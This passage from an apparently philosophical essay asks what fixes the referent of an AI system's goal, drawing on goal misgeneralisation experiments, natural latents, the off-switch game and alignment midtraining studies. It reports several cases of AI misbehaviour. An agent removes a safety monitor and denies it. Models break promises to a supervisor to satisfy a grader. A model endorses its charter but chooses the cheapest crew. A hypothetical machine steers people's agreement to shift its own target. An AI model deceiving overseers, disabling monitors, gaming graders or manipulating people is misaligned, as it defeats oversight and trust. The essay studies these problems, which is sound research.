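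OpenAI does not direct its models at what is good in general either. *Our approach to the model spec* describes benefiting humanity as OpenAI's own goal, not one for its models to pursue autonomously. The models are to follow a chain of command that includes the Spec and the instructions of OpenAI, developers and users. OpenAI says it would otherwise have to judge moral questions on a very broad scale. Sawyer thinks that our concepts can be directed at moral facts that a whole community has missed. OpenAI directs its models at the intentions of particular people, who may have missed those facts too, and sets some firm boundaries that work more like descriptions. Even so, it asks models to consider what it meant by its own instructions, including those in the Spec, as well as what they literally say.

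The Spec therefore mixes the two approaches, with something like a pointer to what people intend operating within limits that OpenAI has written down. Whether the pointer is precise enough depends on the hard cases, where a person's words, expectations and interests diverge. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples help little with these cases because several considerations support the same answer. Such examples would not teach a model which consideration should decide the answer, just as showing someone only an echidna would not teach them whether the word for it means "echidna" or "mammal".

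The Spec is also only a statement of what OpenAI wants. The company admits that its models do not yet fully reflect it, and is trying new ways to train them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, notes that a week earlier OpenAI had said one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. The denial may have been a simple error. But if the agent was hiding what it had done, it probably understood that people wanted the monitor left alone, and a clearer account of what they wanted would not have helped.

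## What fixes the referent of an AI system's goal

An AI system that understands what people want may still pursue something else, and its training may fit several answers about what its goal is directed at. If a designer insists that the goal must be the one she had in mind because she trained the system to pursue it, critics can accuse her of circular reasoning, as they can Haslanger and Sawyer. She has an advantage over someone studying what "marriage" meant in 1900, because she can change the system's surroundings and watch what it does.

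### The coin at the end of the level

In the best-known experiment of this sort, described in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. They used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and could earn points only that way. In every training level the coin lay at the far right, next to a wall, so the rewards fitted "reach the coin" and "go to the end" equally well.

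The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the enemies and ran to the end of the level, usually ignoring the coin. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but seems to pursue a goal its designers did not intend.

"Go to the end" was ambiguous too, since the agent might have been heading for the wall. When the researchers let the character pass through the wall, it ran straight through all 114 times it got there. But the agent's critic, the part that estimates future reward, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and its estimates hardly changed when a coin was in view. The agent may have had no single goal, since the part that chose its moves kept it going right, past the place where the critic's estimates were highest.

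In another game, the agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When offered a yellow gem and a red line instead, it went for the gem 89 per cent of the time. The qua problem arises here too, because the yellow line was a sample of both yellow things and lines.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agent went for it far more often. Rohin Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that scattering the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough to make the agent go for coins anywhere.

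The agent in *CoinRun* (2023) learned to pursue the coin, even though the coin was always at the end of the levels where the agent earned rewards. It kept learning in levels with the coin elsewhere, but got no information about rewards there. An agent can learn from such levels that the coin and the end of the level are different things, but not which of the two its designers cared about, so the preference for coins must have come from somewhere else, such as the design of the learning method.

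### What decides when the rewards do not

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a general result about such cases in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. If two goals recommend the same behaviour in every training situation but very different behaviour elsewhere, and the training method does not favour some agents that do well in training over others, then it may produce an agent with the wrong goal.

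Real training methods are not so impartial. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes, most of them first on one object and then on another. They then offered each agent 276 pairs of objects, most of them new to it. In about 90 per cent of the pairs held back for testing, a single score for each object correctly predicted which of the two an agent would choose more often. Shape generally mattered more than colour, the reverse of what happened with the yellow gem. Preferences from the first stage of training survived the second, and reversing the training order could change the result considerably when the two objects shared a feature.

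These preferences determined what the agents pursued, but for reasons unrelated to what anyone wanted. An agent that learned about red crosses before black ones is no more likely to have the goal its designer meant than one that learned about them in the opposite order.

A designer can do better by looking for situations that separate the candidates. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) explain why those situations have to be common enough. For example, a mouse might get 1 point for finding cheese, which is in the top left corner of the maze in 98 per cent of the training levels. A mouse that always goes to that corner loses at most 0.02 points per level on average. If training stops once the mouse is within 0.05 points of the best possible score, it may produce a mouse that cares only about the corner.

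Their remedy is to choose levels by regret, the difference between the best possible score on a level and the mouse's actual score. If the mouse ignores the cheese, regret is highest on levels with cheese outside the corner, so it gets more of those levels. They prove that a mouse trained almost perfectly to keep its worst regret low will go for the cheese wherever it is. In their experiments, ordinary training went wrong unless about 10 per cent of levels separated the two goals, but with the new methods 1 per cent was enough. In a harder game with keys and chests, one of the new methods did worse than ordinary training because it estimated regret badly.

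The proof assumes that the reward is reliable in exactly the levels that separate the goals. That is easy to arrange for cheese but would be much harder for a goal such as justice or a good marriage, because the designer would have to know the right answer in disputed cases. The method makes a system learn a distinction that its designer can already draw, so she can't use it to discover what her own words referred to.

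### Structure in the world

Perhaps the world can draw some of these distinctions for her. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when a variable in one model of the world is sure to have a counterpart in another. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two things they can observe, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different latent variables. Alice's latent variable, Λ, is natural if it meets two conditions:

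1. Mediation: once Λ is known, X₁ gives no further information about X₂. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
2. Redundancy: either observation alone is enough to work out Λ, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

Suppose someone draws two cards from separate packs so that they always have the same colour but are otherwise unrelated. Their shared colour is a natural latent. Anyone can see it on either card, and once they know it, they can learn nothing more about the second card from the first.

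Now suppose that Bob explains the cards in his own way, perhaps by a complicated story about the dealer. His latent variable need only meet the mediation condition too. The cards share their colour, and everything they share has to go through Bob's variable, so his variable must contain the colour. Wentworth and Lorell prove more generally that if Λ is natural, then it is a function of any latent variable that Bob could use to explain the same observations.

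They also prove that only natural latents have this guarantee. Bob could use the first card as his latent variable, since anyone who knows the first card can learn nothing more about it from the second. Alice must therefore be able to work out her variable from the first card alone. Bob could also have used the second card, so she must be able to work out her variable from that card alone too. Together these requirements are the redundancy condition.

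The results still hold, with a bounded error, when the conditions are only approximately true. Suppose Carol tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does the same again. The two batches will nearly always agree. After seeing the second batch, the remaining uncertainty about the first result averages about 0.058 bits, compared with 1 bit for a fair toss. The theorem then implies that anyone who knows the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about Carol's result.

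Temperature is another example. Any moderately large portion of a gas in equilibrium gives almost the same estimate of the temperature, and two portions that are well apart have little else in common. So de Blanc's agent, whose goal was to keep part of a room at a certain temperature, might be able to keep that goal when it learns quantum physics. If its old and new models make the same predictions about the portions of gas, and the new model explains whatever connects those portions, then the new model contains something that corresponds to temperature.

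This is the best argument so far that a pointer goal can avoid circularity. The two conditions concern only probabilities, so they don't require assuming that the old and new models are about the same thing. But the guarantee covers less than a designer would like.

Many distributions have no natural latent. If a high number on one card also made a high number on the other a little more likely, no variable would meet both conditions exactly, because a single card would not reveal whatever explains that tendency. The theorem also requires the two models to make the same predictions. De Blanc's agent first believed that the corridor had four squares and then that it had five, and the two models predict different numbers of steps from one end to the other.

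Even where a natural latent exists, it may not separate the candidates. In the original CoinRun levels, knowing where the level ended was enough to know where the coin was, so a variable for the coin's position and a variable for the end carry the same information, and the theorem treats them as equivalent. Wentworth and Lorell also note that agents who want to communicate still have to find out which words refer to natural latents, and over which parts of the world. Being a monotreme and being a mammal might both be natural latents, over different collections of animals, and the theorem would not show which one a speaker meant.

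### When there is nothing more to learn

A participant in an online discussion of AI goals described a case in which the facts do not determine what a goal refers to. An AI system sets out to make lots of watery stuff, then discovers that some water contains ordinary hydrogen and some contains the isotope deuterium. Its preferences between the two might conflict, so that it wastes resources undoing its own work. It might reflect and decide that it had wanted heavy water all along. Or it might settle on 90 per cent heavy water and 10 per cent ordinary water.

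Which of these happens depends on how the system reflects, since the chemistry is the same in each case. Chemists counted heavy water as water because of what they wanted to explain. The system could adopt their purposes or those of someone who is thirsty, and it could learn everything about isotopes without learning which it should adopt. Another participant suggested that such a system might avoid irreversible actions while it had a chance of finding out what the goal was supposed to mean. That is sensible if the person who asked for water meant something definite, but they may never have heard of deuterium, and so may not have meant either to include heavy water or to exclude it.

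Some people conclude more generally that there is no ready-made relation of reference for an AI system to follow. People can make up a label that refers to nothing, and one sceptic in a similar discussion admitted to having once thought that "human values" pointed at something as surely as a finger points at an object. If we give a system some examples and tell it to find the pattern behind them, the result depends on which patterns are simple for that system and how abstract a pattern it is set to look for. We can't correct these settings by checking whether the system has learned human values well, because that check would already require an account of human values.

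The usual reply is that people somehow manage to refer to things. Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn words from a handful of examples, so they must have ruled out most possible referents before they hear the word. A pattern also doesn't need sharp boundaries to be real. Nobody can say exactly when a sprouting acorn becomes a tree, but botanists learn a lot about trees in general by studying a few of them.

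I find this reply convincing about trees.

 

It is weaker for the goals people argue about. Two strangers will usually point to the same sort of thing if asked to point to a tree, but they may not if asked to point to a just society.

Philosophers have begun to apply externalism to AI systems directly. In "Do Language Models' Words Refer?" (2024), Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argued that a language model's words may refer to things because the text it learned from has the right causal history. If so, a system whose goal is stated in English can have a goal about diamonds without having seen one. In *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), Cappelen and Josh Dever adapted externalist theories to systems unlike human speakers. On one theory they drew on, what a state is about depends on its function. On a theory like that, one might say that the CoinRun agent's goal was the coin, since the coin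 earned the reward, and that the agent was mistaken about where to find it. But the agent ran past coins in plain view, so a theory of reference that implies it was after them would not help a designer predict what it will do.

### Deferring to people

A designer can also let people settle what the goal is. The system treats their instructions and corrections as evidence of what they want, and defers to them when they object.

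Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed in "The Off-Switch Game" (2017) why a system might have reason to do this. Suppose an action has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 to the system's user and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −20. If the system goes ahead, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and if it does nothing, the value is 0. If it lets her decide, and she knows which case she is in, she will allow the action only when it is good for her, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6. The advantage of letting her decide disappears if the system becomes certain of what she wants, and shrinks if she often makes mistakes.

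Instructions can also resolve ambiguities in behaviour. *Masked IRL* (2025) describes a method that learns preferences from demonstrations and instructions, after a language model has clarified any ambiguous instructions. With clarified instructions, the method's average win rate was 21.4 per cent higher than that of an older method trained on the ambiguous ones.

The goals "what she wants" and "what she will approve of" fit the training equally well whenever her approval is correct. Friedl and colleagues describe a system that learns from an engineer's labels to say whether computer code is correct. Even if every label is right, the system may learn to predict what the engineer would say, and the difference will appear only when it meets a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice. The problem is worse if the engineer makes mistakes in training that the system can learn to predict, because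 any system that does as well as possible in training, and would continue to do so in new situations, will then predict what the engineer would say.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to separate the two goals. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training and trained copies of them on invented documents. In some documents, the grader, the automated process that scores a model's answers, rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In others, these preferences are reversed. Each copy then faced a task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A version from late in the run broke the promise 87 per cent of the time when trained on documents in which the grader rewards finishing, and 9 per cent of the time when trained on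 documents in which it rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent.

This is like telling a prospector that his nugget is pyrite and seeing whether he still calls it gold. It suggests that the later model was largely following the grader, although its behaviour in training might have looked like following its developers. Burge's patient deferred to his doctor because he wanted to know about arthritis, but a patient who only wanted the doctor to agree with him would have learned to say the same things.

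### Letting later agreement decide

On Ball's theory, people's later agreement can help determine what a word meant earlier. A designer could borrow the idea and direct a system at whatever people eventually agree that "fairness" or "health" covers. She would then not have to settle in advance what those words cover.

But Ball and Jackman's view gives people's opinions a different role. If a correction is only evidence of what someone wants, a system that pursues what she wants gains nothing by manipulating the correction. If agreement instead determines the goal, changing people's minds becomes a way to achieve it. Ball and Jackman were not writing about AI, but their view seems to imply that a system able to influence the agreement could shift its own target.

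Suppose the druids, who have never seen a plane, ask a machine to make as many aves as it can. Because planes are easier to make than birds, the machine flies one over the village, making sure that nobody sees it on the ground first. Edwin calls it an ave, works out that some aves are not alive, and concludes that he always meant "flying thing". On Jackman's theory he is right, so the machine can fulfil the request by making planes.

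Ball's requirement that people agree on reasonable grounds does not prevent this. The system told no lies and Edwin reasoned well. The system only chose which of two reasonable paths he would take. A designer could tell the system to disregard any agreement it helped bring about, but if a billion people talk to it, there may be few other agreements left. She could refer instead to what people would have agreed on without the system, but for Edwin that has no single answer, since it depends on where he would have seen his first plane.

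### What a designer can stipulate

A designer, unlike the parties to a public dispute, can also lay down a rule. She can decide that hydrogen includes every isotope, that the system must stop and ask when two matches remain, and that the goal depends on what its users meant when they gave the instruction. She doesn't have to show that the word "water" always meant any of this. Nobody can settle the dispute about marriage this way, because neither side has the authority to choose the rule for the other, and each can reject a rule that would make it lose.

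So the analogy with conceptual engineering does not extend to the charge of circularity. The charge was that defenders of a reference-preserving reply assume a disputed claim about what people were already talking about, and a stipulation makes no such claim. But if the designer also claims that the goal she chose is what the public wanted all along, the charge applies to her too, and she needs the same kind of independent evidence that Haslanger needs.

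The rule also has to govern what the system does. Some philosophers hoped to fix reference by adding a theory of reference to their other beliefs, but Putnam objected in 1980 that the theory is more words, which also need interpreting. The standard answer is that causal connections fix reference whether or not anyone describes them. Likewise, giving the system a document that states the designer's rule may not make the rule part of how the system works.

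Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested something close to this. They invented a trading world in which a language model assigns crews to voyages. Before teaching it the task, they trained it on documents totalling 190 million tokens (short pieces of text). One copy's documents described dispatchers who follow a charter that never mentions cost, and another's described dispatchers who maximise profit. Both copies then learned from 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit favoured the same crew. In a further test, they replaced 164 of the examples, or 2 per cent, with ones that favoured the opposite motive. The table shows how often each copy kept to the motive in its documents when the two conflicted.

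| Documents described | All examples ambiguous | 2 per cent of examples against the documents |
|---|---|---|
| Following the charter | 90% | 13% |
| Maximising profit | 92% | 46% |

When the examples left the goal open, the documents determined it, but a few contrary examples then outweighed the documents. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a similar weakness. The effects of documents about misaligned AI tended to disappear after a model went through reasoning training.

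The copy given the contrary examples retained its knowledge of the charter, and in conversation it endorsed the charter about as often as the other copy. Haslanger would say that its manifest and operative concepts differed, as they did at her son's school. In another experiment by Baines and colleagues, which used reinforcement learning, a model trained on the charter often used the charter's ideas to narrow down the crews, sometimes quoting it word for word, and then chose the cheapest crew anyway.
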